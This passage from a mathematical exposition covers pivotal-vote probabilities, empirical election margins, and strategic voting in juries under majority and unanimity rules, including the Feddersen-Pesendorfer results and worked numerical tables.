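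"Pivotal" has a different meaning in part of this literature. Kurz (2016), in *Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index*, analyses a roll call in which members vote yes or no in random order, and defines the pivotal member as the one whose vote first settles the outcome. Every roll call has exactly one such member. If all twelve jurors vote to convict under a 7-of-12 rule, the seventh to speak is pivotal in this sense, but no juror could have changed the verdict by voting differently. Kurz proves that a member's probability of being pivotal in a roll call equals the Shapley–Shubik index whenever the vote distribution is exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a pattern of votes depends only on the number of yes votes. For equal members, this probability is therefore 1/n. By contrast, the chance that exactly k−1 others vote yes, so that one member's vote decides, is 1/n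 at every threshold only if all totals from 0 to n−1 among the others are equally likely.

Straffin thought that real bodies often fall between the two assumptions. In studying how Canadian provinces might vote on constitutional amendments, he suggested treating the four Atlantic provinces as a group with common values, and Quebec and British Columbia as independent. Le Breton and colleagues analyze such groups under majority rule, with each group's yes-rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the groups stay small as the electorate grows, the chance that one vote decides still falls as 1/√n, but with a smaller constant. When every voter belongs to a couple with a shared yes-rate, for example, the chance is about 0.69/√n, compared with 0.80/√n if voters flip coins. If the number of groups stays fixed while the groups grow, the chance falls as 1/n. In a large electorate, agreement within households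 therefore has little effect, but a mood shared by a whole region makes the chance fall faster as the electorate grows.

### A floor under the probability

Choosing a distribution for the yes-rate is the weak point of all these calculations, and Ord shows how far one can get without doing so. Consider the possible vote totals of the other n voters in a two-candidate election, and assume only that their probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall. The peak can't lie on both sides of the 50% mark, so on at least one side the probabilities never fall as one moves in towards the centre. That side contains at least p_u, the probability that the underdog wins. The lowest possible value at the centre results from spreading p_u evenly over the n/2 totals on that side, which gives

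Pr(pivotal) ≥ 2p_u / n.

With n other voters, the chance that one vote decides is at least 1/n if the candidates are evenly matched, and at least 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. Under a rule that requires a share m of the votes, the side of the threshold without the peak in the distribution of vote totals may be the longer one, with nm possible totals. The minimum then becomes p_u/(nm), where p_u is the chance of the less likely result. With 100 other voters, a two-thirds rule and a 25% chance of the less likely result, the chance that one vote decides is at least 1 in 267.

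Barnett gets a somewhat higher floor from the stronger assumptions that the underdog has more than a 10% chance of winning and is more likely to win by less than ten points than by more. Neither argument makes 1/n a floor for every election. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability*, gives the example of California, where 15 to 20 million people vote for president and the chance of a tie is far below 1 in 20 million. Ord's formula allows for this because p_u is tiny there.

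The assumption of a single peak matters much more for juries. In the recurring example, the other eleven jurors cast five or fewer yes votes half the time and seven or more 48% of the time. With a single peak, the chance of exactly six could not be below 0.083, the average when a probability of one half is spread over six totals. The actual chance is 0.024. Ord points out that the proof works with several peaks as long as they all lie on the same side of the threshold, but at simple majority this jury has one on each side. Ord considers this pattern very implausible as a forecast of an election, but it is natural for a group of people who each have good evidence about the same fact.

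The bound still applies to each state separately, because the distribution of yes votes has a single peak once the state is fixed, but it is weak. Given guilt, the chance that five or fewer of the other eleven members vote yes is 1.2%. At k = 7, the bound therefore guarantees that one vote decides at least 0.2% of the time, while the true figure is 3.9%.

### What election results show

If voters toss coins, the typical margin, as a percentage of the vote, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If voters share a yes-rate that varies from one election to the next, margins are about as wide in large electorates as in small ones. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested these predictions in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, using state-by-state results from every US presidential election from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to a power of n. Coin flips imply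 an exponent of −0.5, and a distribution of vote shares that doesn't depend on n implies 0. The best fit was −0.16.

They repeated the analysis with elections to US state legislatures, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and with national elections in Europe, leaving out contests in which the loser received less than 10% of the vote. Every fitted power was closer to 0 than to −0.5. Overall, they estimated the chance of a decisive vote at roughly n^(−0.9). Under that rule, each vote in an electorate a hundred times larger is about 1/63 as likely to decide. This is much closer to the 1/100 given by the 1/n rule than to the 1/10 given by the square-root rule.

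Their explanation is that recessions, scandals and changes of mood move many voters at once. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, but its results are no easier to predict than Vermont's. If it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would vary about a sixth as much. To test this explanation, they removed the national swing from each year's presidential vote by congressional district and randomly assigned the districts to imaginary states. Without the shared swings, the fitted power was −0.494, close to the coin-flip value of −0.5.

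Direct counts of close results give chances of a similar size. Gelman and colleagues (2002) report that about 500 of some 20,000 contested House elections over a century ended within 1,000 votes, and that none was tied. If all margins in that range are equally likely, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 80,000. Usher cites a count of 4,626 Canadian constituency elections, one of which was tied, and a separate estimate based on near ties. Together these suggest a chance of around 1 in 10,000 that one more vote would have changed the winner. For a constituency of 100,000 in which each voter independently chooses one party with a known probability of 49%, Usher calculates a chance of about 1 in 400 billion. One tie is too little evidence to estimate the rate precisely, but it is enough to rule out that figure.

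The disagreement affects how many votes to give each country in an international assembly. Penrose argued that a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million, which would equalise the power of individual citizens if the square-root rule held. Under the 1/n rule, the larger nation should have a hundred times as many. Defenders of the coin-flip model, such as the economist Dennis Leech, reply that it describes voters' right to choose either way, not their behaviour. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi answer that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of their votes as equally likely. According to Le Breton and colleagues, Penrose had noticed by 1952 that the margins in 26 American presidential elections were far wider than independent voting would produce, and concluded that Americans voted in blocs.

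## When is it rational for a member to vote as her own evidence says?

Whether a member should vote informatively, that is, as her own signal indicates, depends on how the others vote. The natural starting point is the case where they all vote informatively. If she then does best to follow her own signal too, informative voting is an equilibrium.

### Counting the other signals

When the other n−1 members vote informatively, every yes comes from a g signal and every no from an i signal. If a member is pivotal, k−1 of her colleagues hold g signals and the other n−k hold i signals. She doesn't know who holds which, but only the count matters because all the signals are equally accurate. In that case, the whole committee, including her, holds k signals of guilt if hers is g and k−1 if hers is i.

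Write β(j, n) for the probability of guilt given j guilty signals out of n. Each g multiplies the odds of guilt by p/(1−p) and each i divides them by the same amount, so with prior π

β(j, n) / (1 − β(j, n)) = π/(1−π) · (p/(1−p))^(2j−n).

The exponent is the lead of g signals over i signals, so seven against five is exactly as strong as two against none.

Since a member should vote as if she were pivotal, and convict only above q, informative voting is an equilibrium exactly when

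β(k−1, n) ≤ q ≤ β(k, n).

The left inequality keeps a member with an i signal voting no, and the right one keeps a member with a g signal voting yes. With equal priors the condition in odds form is

(p/(1−p))^(2k−n−2) ≤ q/(1−q) ≤ (p/(1−p))^(2k−n).

In *Committee decisions*, Laslier and Weibull (2006) derive the general version, in which members may have different priors and a signal may be more accurate in one state than in the other.

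In the recurring example, p/(1−p) is 4 and q/(1−q) is 9. At k = 7, a pivotal juror with an i signal knows that the twelve signals split six to six, so she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5. With a g signal, she knows that they split seven to five in favor of guilt, which makes the odds of guilt 16 to 1 and the probability 0.94. Her threshold of doubt, 0.9, lies between the two probabilities, so she votes as her signal says. At k = 8, a pivotal juror with an i signal knows that seven other jurors have g signals, so she puts the probability of guilt at 0.94 and wants to vote yes. At k = 6, a pivotal juror with a g signal knows that the signals split six to six, so she wants to vote no.

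The same arithmetic gives the preferences that each threshold would suit.

| Threshold (n = 12, p = 0.8, even priors) | A wrongful conviction is this many times as bad as a wrongful acquittal | Threshold of doubt q |
|---|---|---|
| k = 6 | 1/16 to 1 | 0.06 to 0.5 |
| k = 7 | 1 to 16 | 0.5 to 0.94 |
| k = 8 | 16 to 256 | 0.94 to 0.996 |
| k = 10 | 4,096 to 65,536 | 0.9998 to 0.99998 |
| k = 12 | about 1 million to 17 million | 0.999999 to 0.99999994 |

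William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. With that ten-to-one ratio, informative voting is rational at k = 7. Under unanimity, it is rational only if q is above about 0.999999, meaning that jurors would rather free a million guilty defendants than convict one innocent one.

### One threshold and the best use of the signals

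The range for each threshold ends where the next one begins, so together the ranges cover everything from β(0, n) to β(n, n), overlapping only at their endpoints. The value q therefore falls into exactly one range, unless it sits on the boundary between two, where both thresholds work. k* denotes the threshold whose range contains q.

Extreme cases are an exception. If twelve jurors have signals that are right only 54% of the time, the probability of guilt is just 87% even when all twelve signals are g. With q = 0.9, that is too low to justify a conviction, so no threshold from 1 to 12 makes informative voting an equilibrium.

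k* is also the best threshold for pooling the signals. Someone who could see all n of them would convict whenever β(j, n) is at least q, which happens whenever j is at least k*. A committee that votes informatively under k* reaches the same verdict as that observer every time. In the recurring example, it convicts 98% of guilty defendants and 0.4% of innocent ones. If the same jurors voted informatively under unanimity, they would acquit 93% of the guilty.

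Austen-Smith and Banks proved that, among equally competent members with the same aims, a k-of-n rule makes the best use of informative votes if and only if informative voting is an equilibrium under it. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) gives a short argument that the best rule makes informative voting an equilibrium. Suppose a rule is the best possible for informative votes, yet one member could help the committee by always voting yes. Changing the rule to count her ballot as a yes whatever she marks would then improve on the best possible rule, which is a contradiction. The argument needs a rule that is best among all rules, including those that treat members differently. The best k-of-n rule meets this condition when members are equally competent, but may not when they differ in skill.

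### What moves the right threshold

Solving the condition for k shows that k* is the smallest whole number that is at least

n/2 + [ln(q/(1−q)) − ln(π/(1−π))] / (2 · ln(p/(1−p))).

The first term is half the committee's size. The second is the number of votes to add for the members' caution, their prior and the quality of their evidence. In the recurring example the second term is 0.79, so k* is 6.79 rounded up to 7.

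The threshold k* rises slowly as members become more cautious, because it depends on the logarithm of how bad they consider a wrongful conviction. When signals are 80% accurate, adding one vote to the threshold is right only if a wrongful conviction becomes 16 times worse. This is because changing one signal from i to g raises the lead of g signals over i signals by two, and each unit of lead multiplies the odds of guilt by 4.

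Signal accuracy matters more. With twelve jurors and q = 0.9, k* is 7 whenever signals are right at least 75% of the time. It rises to 8 at 70% accuracy, 9 at 60% and 12 at 55%. At 55%, informative voting is rational under a unanimity rule, because all twelve signals must point to guilt to bring the probability of guilt above 0.9.

This bears on Scotland's change from requiring eight votes in 15 to requiring ten. With q still at 0.9 and even prior odds, the right threshold is eight if jurors' signals are at least 90% accurate, nine if they are between about 68% and 90% accurate, and ten if they are between about 61% and 68% accurate. So the reform would suit jurors whose private reading of a trial is rather unreliable. Nobody knows how accurate real jurors' signals are, and the right threshold would also change with q.

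Adding two members to the committee raises k* by one but leaves the number of votes added for caution unchanged, so those votes become a smaller share of the total. In the recurring example, k* is 7 in a committee of 12 (58%), 52 in a committee of 101, and 502 in a committee of 1,001. Laslier and Weibull prove that in very large committees the best share of votes depends only on how accurate the signals are, and not on members' preferences or priors, as long as these are not arbitrarily extreme. If signals are equally accurate in both states, the share tends to one half. If signals are right 80% of the time for innocent defendants and 70% for guilty ones, it tends to about 44%.

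A stronger prior belief in guilt lowers k*. Prior odds of 16 to 1 in favour of guilt count as much as two g signals, so they lower k* by one. With q = 0.9, it is rational for jurors to vote as their own signals indicate under the 7-of-12 rule if the prior probability of guilt is between 36% and 90%. Under unanimity, it is rational only if that probability is below about 1 in 116,000.

In a trial, the prior has to include everything the jurors heard together in court, since only their private readings count as signals. That shared evidence differs from case to case, while the law fixes k in advance. For twelve jurors, k* is 8 if the probability of guilt given the shared evidence alone is 20%, and 6 if it is 95%, so no fixed threshold can make informative voting rational in every trial.

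### What Condorcet's theorem took for granted

Most proofs of Condorcet's theorem assume sincere voting, which seems reasonable because everyone wants the better alternative to win. Austen-Smith and Banks tested that assumption in a model like the jury's, with simple majority rule and a signal that may be more accurate in one state than in the other.

Condorcet's conclusion follows from rational behaviour only if sincere voting is both informative and an equilibrium. If sincere voting is not informative, the ballots carry no private evidence to add up. With equal accuracy and even priors, it is informative only when q lies between 1−p and p, so that a member deciding alone would follow her signal. The recurring example does not meet this condition, so its equilibrium at k = 7 is informative but not sincere.

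The second requirement follows from the first when the committee has an odd number of members, it decides by simple majority, and its members' signals are equally accurate in both states. The exponents in the honesty condition then become −1 and 1, and the condition reduces to 1−p ≤ q ≤ p, which is the first requirement. When a member's vote decides, the others' votes cancel however large the committee is, as in the nine-member jury that split four to four. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich extend this to members of unequal skill. If the two states have the same prior probability and the same cost of a mistake, and each member is equally accurate in both, informative voting is rational under any rule that reverses its verdict when everybody reverses their vote.

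Now suppose the accuracies differ a little, so that a signal is right 80% of the time if the defendant is guilty and 75% of the time if he is innocent, with even priors and both mistakes equally bad. An even split among the others no longer cancels out. One g and one i together have probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under guilt and 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 under innocence, so each such pair multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.853. A member's own g signal multiplies them by 0.8/0.25 = 3.2, which outweighs seven pairs but not eight. Sincere voting is therefore an equilibrium under majority rule in a committee of 15. In a committee of 17, a pivotal member with a g signal puts the probability of guilt at 47% and should vote to acquit, so the right threshold is ten votes rather than nine.

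If the accuracies differ at all, there is a committee size beyond which sincere voting under simple majority is never an equilibrium. Laslier and Weibull show that this theorem still holds when members have different priors and weigh the two mistakes differently.

The more the reliability of the evidence differs between the two possible states, the fewer voters it takes before a member should stop voting as her own evidence says. In *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025) describe a community voting on strict pandemic rules, where 90% of people see alarming signs if the risk is high and 60% see them even if it is low. If high and low risk are equally likely beforehand, this can happen with only three voters. Suppose the other two vote on their own evidence and disagree, and the third sees an alarming sign. The chance that the risk is high is then only 36%, so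 she should vote against the rules.

The theorem addresses whether sincere voting is exactly optimal, not how much a member gains by departing from it. In the committee of 17, a member with a g signal who switches to acquittal gains only about 0.0002, on a scale where a wrong verdict is a loss of 0.5, because she is pivotal less than 1% of the time and nearly indifferent when she is. Still, the result means that common aims alone do not justify assuming sincere voting, and Austen-Smith and Banks concluded that the claim that majorities always do better than individuals still lacked a foundation in rational choice.

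### If everyone wants the same thing

Andrew McLennan supplied much of that foundation in 1998, with an argument that does not assume that anyone votes sincerely. Under any fixed voting rule, some combination of the members' strategies gives the highest expected payoff, which all members share. That combination must be an equilibrium, because if one member could gain by changing only her own strategy, everyone else would gain by the same amount, and the original combination would not have been the best.

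Condorcet's conclusion follows, because sincere voting is one of the available combinations of strategies, and the best combination, which is an equilibrium, does at least as well. So whenever sincere voting makes the committee more reliable than a single member, or drives its errors to zero as it grows, some equilibrium does too. When the members are all in the same position, there is also such an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy. Suppose they all use the best shared strategy, and one of them could gain by changing hers. If everyone shifted very slightly towards her new strategy, the gains would add up, so the shared strategy would not have been the best.

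If Ann, Ben and Cara all vote informatively under unanimity, with q = 0.7 as before, their expected loss is 0.076 per trial. Their best combination of strategies is for Ann to vote yes whatever she sees while Ben and Cara follow their signals, which lowers the loss to 0.068. This is an equilibrium because Ann should vote yes even on an i signal, as in the earlier example, while Ben is pivotal only when Cara holds g, so his own i signal brings the probability of guilt back to 50% and he should vote no.

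But the argument gives no reason why Ann in particular should be the one who always votes yes. If Ann and Ben both always vote yes, the loss rises to 0.1, and if all three do, they convict everyone and lose 0.35. If they cannot assign roles and must all use the same strategy, the lowest loss they can achieve is 0.075, with a mixed strategy. There are also equilibria in which members ignore the evidence, such as the one in which all three always vote to acquit, with a loss of 0.15. McLennan proved that a good equilibrium exists, but not that members will find it.

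Han and colleagues show that, in a large class of majority votes, there is no equilibrium in which members with the same preferences all follow the same strategy without randomising. In any equilibrium, members must either randomise with carefully calculated probabilities or behave differently from colleagues who want the same thing. The researchers doubt that real voters could work out such an equilibrium, let alone all settle on the same one.

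McLennan's argument compares strategies under a given rule, so it doesn't show that the rule itself is a good one. Ann, Ben and Cara would lose only 0.052 if they voted informatively under majority rule, less than in the best equilibrium under unanimity. The argument also assumes that members share a common payoff. If they weigh the two mistakes differently, a departure that helps one member may hurt the others, so the strategies that are best for the group need not be an equilibrium.

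### How firm is the case against sincere voting?

A member of the 17-person committee draws her conclusion from an even split because she is certain that all her colleagues vote on their signals. *Sincere Voting in Large Elections* (Acharya and Meirowitz, 2014) removes that certainty by adding an unknown number of voters who have no evidence and are indifferent between the alternatives. A tie in a large electorate could then mean either that an extraordinary number of people received misleading signals or that many people weren't voting on signals.

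A tie can make the second explanation the more likely one even if it was very improbable beforehand. With 101 members and the 80% and 75% signals from before, a pivotal member who is certain that the others vote on their signals should think innocence almost 2,800 times as likely as guilt before she looks at her own signal. If she instead allows a one-in-a-million chance that the other 100 are all tossing coins, the factor falls to about 1.6, because ties are so rare among voters who follow their signals that coin tossing accounts for most of the ties that occur. A g signal multiplies the odds of guilt by 3.2, so it is again enough to decide her vote.

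Acharya and Meirowitz prove that every situation of the Condorcet type has another arbitrarily close to it in which sincere voting is an equilibrium once the electorate is large enough. The equilibrium requires the indifferent voters to vote yes at a suitable rate, but they have no reason to choose that rate over another because they don't care about the result. So this proof too establishes that a good equilibrium exists without showing how voters would reach it.

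Members may also dislike voting against their own judgement. Laslier and Weibull show that under majority rule, however slight this dislike is, sincere voting becomes the only equilibrium once the committee is large enough, because the chance of being pivotal shrinks as the committee grows while the dislike stays the same. In the committee of 17, a dislike one-thousandth as strong as a member's dislike of a wrong verdict is enough.

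Their result assumes that each member's signal would sway her if she decided alone. That assumption fails in the recurring example, where a juror with a g signal would still acquit if she decided alone, so voting to convict goes against her own judgement. At k = 7 she gains only about 0.0014 by voting to convict, on a scale where a wrongful conviction is a loss of 0.9. If her reluctance outweighs that gain, she votes to acquit, and twelve jurors with the same reluctance would acquit a defendant even if they all held g signals.

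## How do members vote when following their own evidence is not rational?

At any threshold other than k*, the one that makes the best use of the members' signals, some member would gain by departing from informative voting. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) worked out how members vote instead in *Convicting the Innocent*. In their model, requiring a unanimous verdict can make it common both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, and enlarging the jury can raise the chance of convicting an innocent defendant. Many people believe that unanimity makes a jury less likely to convict the innocent and more likely to acquit the guilty.

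As in the basic model, their jurors have equally accurate private signals, start from even odds of guilt, share one threshold of doubt, and vote once, simultaneously and without discussion. If fewer than k of them vote to convict, the defendant is acquitted, so there are no hung juries or retrials. The analysis covers only equilibria in which jurors with the same signal behave alike. Critics have questioned most of these assumptions, above all the ban on discussion. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Feddersen describes the model as abstract and "not a claim about how people actually reason", and he does not recommend abolishing unanimous verdicts on the basis of it.

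### Which members waver

With everyone else's strategy fixed, a pivotal member's odds that the defendant is guilty are (p/(1−p))² times as high if her signal is g as if it is i, which is 16 times when signals are 80% accurate. So if she is willing to convict on an i signal, she strictly prefers to convict on a g, and the same holds for acquittal with the signals reversed. Members with one signal may be indifferent and randomise, but then members with the other signal vote as it indicates.

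Above k*, the members who sometimes vote against their signal are those with i signals. *Recitation 2 Notes*, a set of MIT teaching notes (Gitmez 2017), proves this for unanimity by contradiction. Suppose jurors with g signals sometimes acquit. Jurors with i signals must then always acquit, so every vote to convict comes from a juror with a g signal. A pivotal juror would therefore know that all her colleagues hold g signals, which is enough to make her convict even if she holds an i signal. This contradicts the step that jurors with i signals always acquit.

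If the threshold is between k* and n and only members with g signals ever vote yes, the k−1 yes votes still show k−1 g signals. But some of the n−k no votes can also come from members with g signals, so they are weaker evidence of innocence than n−k i signals would be. Being pivotal is therefore at least as strong a sign of guilt as under informative voting, and above k* that was already enough to make a member with an i signal vote to convict.

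Below k*, the same reasoning applies in reverse, so members with i signals always vote to acquit, and members with g signals vote to convict only some of the time.

### Solving for the mixture

Take a threshold above k*, and let σ(i) be the probability that a member with an i signal votes to convict. Members with g signals always do, so the yes-rates are

x_G = p + (1−p) · σ(i) and x_I = (1−p) + p · σ(i).

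A member randomises only if she is indifferent, which requires that her belief in guilt, given an i signal and given that she is pivotal, equals q exactly. In odds form,

(x_G/x_I)^(k−1) · ((1−x_G)/(1−x_I))^(n−k) · (1−p)/p = q/(1−q).

Only members with i signals ever vote no, and they do so at the same rate whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The ratio (1−x_G)/(1−x_I) is therefore (1−p)/p whatever σ(i) is, and a no vote is exactly as strong as an i signal. The randomising weakens only the yes votes. Write R for x_G/x_I, the factor by which one yes vote multiplies the odds of guilt. The condition becomes

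R = [q/(1−q) · (p/(1−p))^(n−k+1)]^(1/(k−1)),

and solving for σ(i) gives

σ(i) = (p − (1−p)R) / (pR − (1−p)).

Under unanimity, k equals n and the first formula shortens to R = [q/(1−q) · p/(1−p)]^(1/(n−1)).

As σ(i) rises from 0 to 1, R falls steadily from p/(1−p) to 1, so only one value of σ(i) can make members indifferent. Under unanimity, that value is below 1 if q is greater than 1−p. Otherwise, a juror would convict even based on her own i signal alone, and everyone would vote yes.

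For Ann, Ben and Cara under unanimity, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, R is 3.06 and σ(i) is 0.084, so each of them votes to convict on about one i signal in twelve. This small amount of randomising is enough to bring Ann's probability of guilt down to q when she has an i signal and Ben and Cara both vote yes. Their votes multiply the odds of guilt by 9.3 instead of 16, and her signal divides the odds by 4, which leaves 7 to 3, or a probability of 0.7.

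Below k*, the yes-rates are x_G = p · σ(g) and x_I = (1−p) · σ(g), where σ(g) is the probability that a member with a g signal convicts. Here every yes vote is as strong as a g signal and the randomising weakens the no votes. With W for (1−x_G)/(1−x_I), the solution is

W = [q/(1−q) · ((1−p)/p)^k]^(1/(n−k)) and σ(g) = (1−W) / (p − (1−p)W).

It exists only if k guilty signals would justify a conviction with nothing known about the other members. The recurring example fails this condition at k = 1, where the jury acquits everyone.

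Jurors who randomise are hard to picture, because an indifferent juror has no reason of her own to convict with one probability rather than another. The equilibrium value of σ(i) is the one that keeps her colleagues indifferent too. Duggan and Martinelli regard the randomising as an undesirable artefact of allowing only two signals, and show how to remove it. In their version, a signal is a number between 0 and 2. All numbers below 1 are equally strong evidence of innocence, all those above 1 are equally strong evidence of guilt, and a juror convicts if her number exceeds a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.42, a juror who draws 0.3 acquits and one who draws 0.6 convicts, though their evidence is equally strong. No juror randomises, but 58% of jurors with evidence of innocence still vote to convict, the same as in the recurring example under unanimity. A number's position within its range could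 represent a juror's temperament, or anything else that has no bearing on guilt.

### Twelve jurors, twelve thresholds

Feddersen and Pesendorfer apply their solution to the recurring example of twelve jurors, 80% accurate signals and q = 0.9, and get these results.

| Votes needed to convict | Jurors with g who convict | Jurors with i who convict | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted | Innocent share of those convicted |
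|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| 2 | 9% | 0% | 1.96% | 78.2% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 31% | 0% | 3.33% | 40.6% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 51% | 0% | 2.77% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 70% | 0% | 1.85% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 88% | 0% | 1.03% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 0.39% | 1.9% | 0.40% |
| 8 | 100% | 2% | 0.11% | 6.7% | 0.12% |
| 9 | 100% | 14% | 0.25% | 13.5% | 0.29% |
| 10 | 100% | 28% | 0.45% | 24.5% | 0.60% |
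| 11 | 100% | 42% | 0.67% | 41.1% | 1.1% |
| 12 | 100% | 58% | 0.69% | 65.5% | 2.0% |

When the threshold rises from seven votes to eight, the jury convicts fewer than a third as many innocent defendants but acquits more guilty ones. Further increases gradually undo the protection for innocent defendants. At ten votes, they are slightly more likely to be convicted than at seven. Under unanimity, they are nearly twice as likely to be convicted as at seven, and the share of guilty defendants who go free has risen from 1.9% to 65.5%.

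This happens because the expected number of votes to convict an innocent defendant rises faster than the threshold. It goes from 2.6 at k = 8 to 7.9 at k = 12, an increase of 1.2 to 1.5 for each additional vote required. If the defendant is guilty, the expected number rises only from 9.7 to 11.0, because most jurors were already voting to convict. The higher threshold, which was meant to protect innocent defendants, therefore makes them more likely to be convicted and makes guilty defendants less likely to be convicted.

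Lax rules do badly for the opposite reason. At k = 2, a juror is pivotal when one colleague votes yes and ten vote no, and if the ten were following their signals, the defendant would almost certainly be innocent. As a result, only 9% of jurors with g signals vote to convict, and 78% of the guilty go free even though conviction takes only two votes.

Scotland's move from requiring eight of 15 votes for conviction to requiring ten works rather well on these assumptions. With 80% accurate signals, k* for 15 jurors is nine, so the old rule was one vote below k* and the new one is one vote above it. In equilibrium, the change cuts wrongful convictions from 0.34% of innocent defendants to 0.09%, but raises acquittals of the guilty from 0.9% to 4.6%. If jurors followed their signals under both rules, wrongful convictions would fall from 0.42% to 0.01%, so strategic voting keeps most of this reduction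 but not all of it.

The evidence that all jurors hear makes a large difference under unanimity. Suppose it puts the probability of guilt at 80% before jurors consider their private signals. Gitmez's version of the indifference condition allows any prior, and the formula for R changes only in that q/(1−q) is divided by the prior odds, here 4 to 1. The chance that a juror with an i signal votes to convict rises from 58% to 72%, and the unanimous jury now convicts 4.5% of innocent defendants instead of 0.7%. Under the 7-of-12 rule the figure stays at 0.39%, because jurors still do best to follow their signals. An innocent defendant facing such evidence is thus more than ten times as likely to be convicted under unanimity as under a bare majority.

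### How strategy changes the chance of deciding

When jurors vote strategically, their rates of voting yes change, and so does the chance that one vote decides the outcome. In the recurring example, the effect is small when the threshold is just above k* and large when it is near unanimity.

| Chance that one vote decides | k = 7 | k = 8 | k = 9 | k = 10 | k = 11 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
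| All jurors follow their signals | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.118 | 0.043 |
| Jurors vote as in equilibrium | 0.024 | 0.054 | 0.095 | 0.145 | 0.191 | 0.194 |

Under unanimity, the probability that a juror votes to convict rises from 0.8 to 0.915 if the defendant is guilty and from 0.2 to 0.661 if he is innocent. The other eleven jurors then all vote to convict with probability 0.377 if he is guilty and 0.0105 if he is innocent. The average, 0.194, is the probability that a juror's vote decides the verdict, and it is more than four times as high as under informative voting. A juror's vote is now most likely to be decisive under unanimity, rather than at k = 10 as under informative voting.

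We can also check the equilibrium with these numbers. A juror is 36 times as likely to be pivotal if the defendant is guilty (0.377 against 0.0105). Her own i signal divides those odds by 4, leaving 9 to 1, or a probability of guilt of 0.9, which equals q. If every juror had followed her signal, the ratio would have been 4^11, about 4 million, and a juror with an i signal would have been almost certain of guilt.

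The ratio is 36 at every threshold from 8 to 12 because the indifference condition fixes it. In this range, a stricter rule changes how often a juror is pivotal and how her colleagues vote, but it no longer changes what she should infer from being pivotal. For thresholds from 2 to 6 the ratio is 2.25, and a g signal multiplies it by 4 to give the same 9 to 1.

### Is strategic voting to blame?

Strategic voting is worse for innocent defendants but better by the jurors' own preferences. If all twelve jurors followed their signals, a unanimous jury would convict only about four innocent defendants in a billion, but it would acquit so many guilty ones that the expected loss would be 0.047 per trial. Strategic voting lowers that loss to 0.036 under a rule that does not suit the jurors' preferences.

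A single juror deciding alone would acquit everyone, at a loss of 0.05. Twelve jurors under a unanimity rule reduce that loss by only a little more than a quarter, while under a 7-of-12 rule they reduce it to 0.0027. A legislature that fears wrongful convictions far more than its jurors do has particular reason to be disappointed with unanimity, which convicts a larger share of innocent defendants than the 7-of-12 rule. An 8-of-12 rule would serve that legislature best.

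A unanimous jury can do better if jurors with the same signal play different roles, as Ann, Ben and Cara did when Ann always voted yes. Ryan (2019) notes in *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* that most work since McLennan's has nevertheless kept to the symmetric case. In the recurring example, suppose that three jurors follow their signals and the other nine always vote to convict. A follower with an i signal is pivotal only if the other two hold g signals. The probability of guilt is then 80%, so she acquits. A juror who always convicts is pivotal only if all three followers hold g signals. The probability of guilt is then 94% even if her own signal is i, so she still prefers to convict. The loss is 0.028, lower than in the symmetric equilibrium, but this jury of twelve convicts exactly when a unanimous jury of three would.

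The symmetric mixture may also be hard to sustain. If one juror becomes slightly more willing to convict on an i signal, her yes vote becomes weaker evidence of guilt, so her colleagues have reason to acquit more often on theirs. Their yes votes then become stronger evidence, which gives her reason to convict every time, and the jurors end up in different roles. A companion paper to *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* argues that unanimity's poor performance in the 1998 model depends on unstable equilibria. If so, the symmetric figures predict a unanimous jury's behavior less reliably than they appear to, although the three-juror arrangement above still acquits 49% of the guilty and convicts 0.8% of the innocent.

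### Larger unanimous juries

Adding a juror to a unanimous jury adds one more person who might block a conviction. It also makes every juror with an i signal more willing to convict, because her vote now matters only if more colleagues have voted yes. When signals are right 70% of the time and q = 0.5, the second effect is larger. In the symmetric equilibrium, the share of innocent defendants convicted rises from 9% with two jurors to 14% with three, 19% with six and 21% with twelve.

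As the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant tends to

[(1−q)(1−p) / (qp)]^(p/(2p−1)),

and the chance of convicting a guilty one tends to the same base raised to the power (1−p)/(2p−1). For p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, the limits are 22.7% of the innocent convicted and 47% of the guilty acquitted. Twelve jurors under a 7-of-12 rule, where following one's signal is an equilibrium, would convict 3.9% of the innocent and acquit 11.8% of the guilty. If the rule demands any fixed share of the votes short of all of them, both errors vanish as the jury grows.

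The limits arise because the distribution of the number of dissenters barely changes once the jury is large. In the recurring example, suppose a jury of 1,000 must be unanimous to convict and the defendant is innocent. About 800 jurors hold i signals, but on average fewer than five of them vote to acquit. The number of dissenters is close to a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, with a mean of about 4.8 if the defendant is innocent and 1.2 if he is guilty. Adding jurors barely changes those means, because each juror dissents less often as the jury grows. The jury convicts when no one dissents, which happens 0.8% of the time if the defendant is innocent and 30% of the time if he is guilty.

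The alarming 22.7% figure depends heavily on q. A juror with q = 0.5 convicts on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than criminal courts require. If the signals stay at 70% and q rises to 0.9, the limits become 0.5% of the innocent convicted and 90% of the guilty acquitted. In this model, then, the errors that cautious jurors make under unanimity are mostly acquittals of the guilty.

### A floor under the share of innocent people convicted

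Feddersen and Pesendorfer also prove that under unanimity the share of convicted defendants who are innocent cannot fall below a certain level, however large the jury. Unless the jury convicts everyone regardless of the evidence,

Pr(innocent | convicted) ≥ (1−q)(1−p)² / (qp² + (1−q)(1−p)²).

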